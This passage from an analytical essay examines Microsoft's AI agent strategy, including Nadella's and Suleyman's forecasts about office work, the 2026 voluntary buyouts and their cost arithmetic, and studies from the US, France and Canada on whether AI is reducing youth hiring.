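Microsoft's commercial interest is more likely to affect what Nadella emphasises than whether he is right. Some of the best protections in the invoice example earn Microsoft little or nothing. The company using the agent can set a payment limit in its own payment system, phone suppliers to confirm new bank accounts, delete old tokens, or decide that an agent shouldn't handle payments at all. Customers who already object to paying to make agents safe have good reason to try these measures first.

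### Forecasts about office work

Microsoft expects some of the money for agents to come from budgets that now pay for other things. Nadella told investors in April that technology budgets might grow through "reallocation from other line items on the income statement, like OpEx" (operating expenses, which include many salaries). In *Building the system for AI at work*, Spataro (2026), a marketing chief at Microsoft, told customers that spending on agents' usage is an investment and "belongs to the business the way headcount does". Neither he nor Nadella told companies to dismiss people, but a department with a fixed budget would have to cut other spending to pay for agents.

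Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had made the much bolder forecast that AI would take over white-collar work within about 18 months. In June 2026 he said AI would automate mundane tasks in that time but not take over white-collar jobs. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*, called this a reversal.

Automating tasks is different from automating whole jobs, but it can still reduce the number of jobs. Suppose ten clerks each spend 60% of their time matching invoices to orders. If agents take over all the matching, the remaining work would occupy four people. The company could keep all ten and have them negotiate better prices or chase late deliveries, or it could keep four. Suleyman's restated forecast is compatible with either outcome.

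Nadella imagines people directing large numbers of agents, as in his example of 20,000 employees with 20 million agents. The example doesn't give the company's headcount before it had the agents. When Thompson raised the fear of job losses, Nadella said the industry was too absorbed in its own success and asked why anybody would want it to succeed if it didn't create opportunity. He wanted people to have "real dignity in their work", but he didn't forecast how many would have jobs.

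Nadella's vision also fits Microsoft's pricing. If customers pay for each employee and for the agents' usage, Microsoft earns most when customers keep their staff and give everyone many agents. Microsoft therefore has a reason to want office jobs to survive, although it could also profit from a customer that cut staff if the customer's agent usage more than made up for the lost employee fees.

### Microsoft's buyouts

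On 26 October 2026, Microsoft announced voluntary buyouts, which are payments to employees who agree to leave. ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), an Associated Press report, said that 60,000 people in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States were eligible, or about 27% of the workforce. *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) rounded the share up in its headline.

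Far fewer people are likely to leave than the roughly 60,000 who are eligible. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, notes that just over 30% of eligible employees accepted a retirement offer earlier in the year. At the same rate, about 18,000 people, or 8% of the workforce, would leave, though employees who are not close to retirement may respond differently. Employees have until December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December.

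Both news reports link the offer to Microsoft's heavy spending on AI. Cutting jobs to offset the cost of data centres is different from cutting them because software has taken over the tasks. Millward cites the investment bank KeyBanc, which thought Microsoft was protecting its profit margins as those costs rose. The savings could pay for only a small part of the construction. If each of 18,000 departing employees cost $300,000 a year, an assumed figure, Microsoft would save $5.4 billion a year, about 3% of the roughly $170 billion it expects to invest in 2026.

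When Microsoft eliminated about 4,800 jobs in July, Amy Coleman, its chief people officer, wrote that those roles "are not being replaced by AI", though she acknowledged that AI was changing how people work. Her October post about the buyouts didn't mention AI. Employers have reasons to play down replacement, so her statement doesn't settle whether AI replaced workers, but none of these reports identifies a group of Microsoft employees whose work was taken over by AI agents.

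### Young workers

If agents are replacing people, the effect might appear first among new employees, because companies often give them routine work and can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not the employer uses AI for them.

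The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But it found no discernible fall in total employment. These findings fit the idea that companies are hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak labour market could explain at least part of the decline.

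The three findings can all be correct, since they cover different countries and measure different things. Together they make it plausible that AI has affected young people in some occupations, but they contain no sign of a general loss of jobs. They are also weak evidence about agents in particular, because the French decline is measured from late 2022, when most companies had no agents, and because people can use a chatbot at work without giving any software an account.

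Giving an agent an account does not show that it replaces a person. The invoice agent's entry in the directory would look the same whether the company had dismissed a clerk, moved her to another job, or never employed one because the finance manager checked the invoices. Companies gave accounts to ordinary software before AI agents arrived, and most of that software did work that no person had done before. To find out whether agents are replacing people, researchers would have to compare hiring, departures, hours and the amount of work done at similar companies with and without agents.
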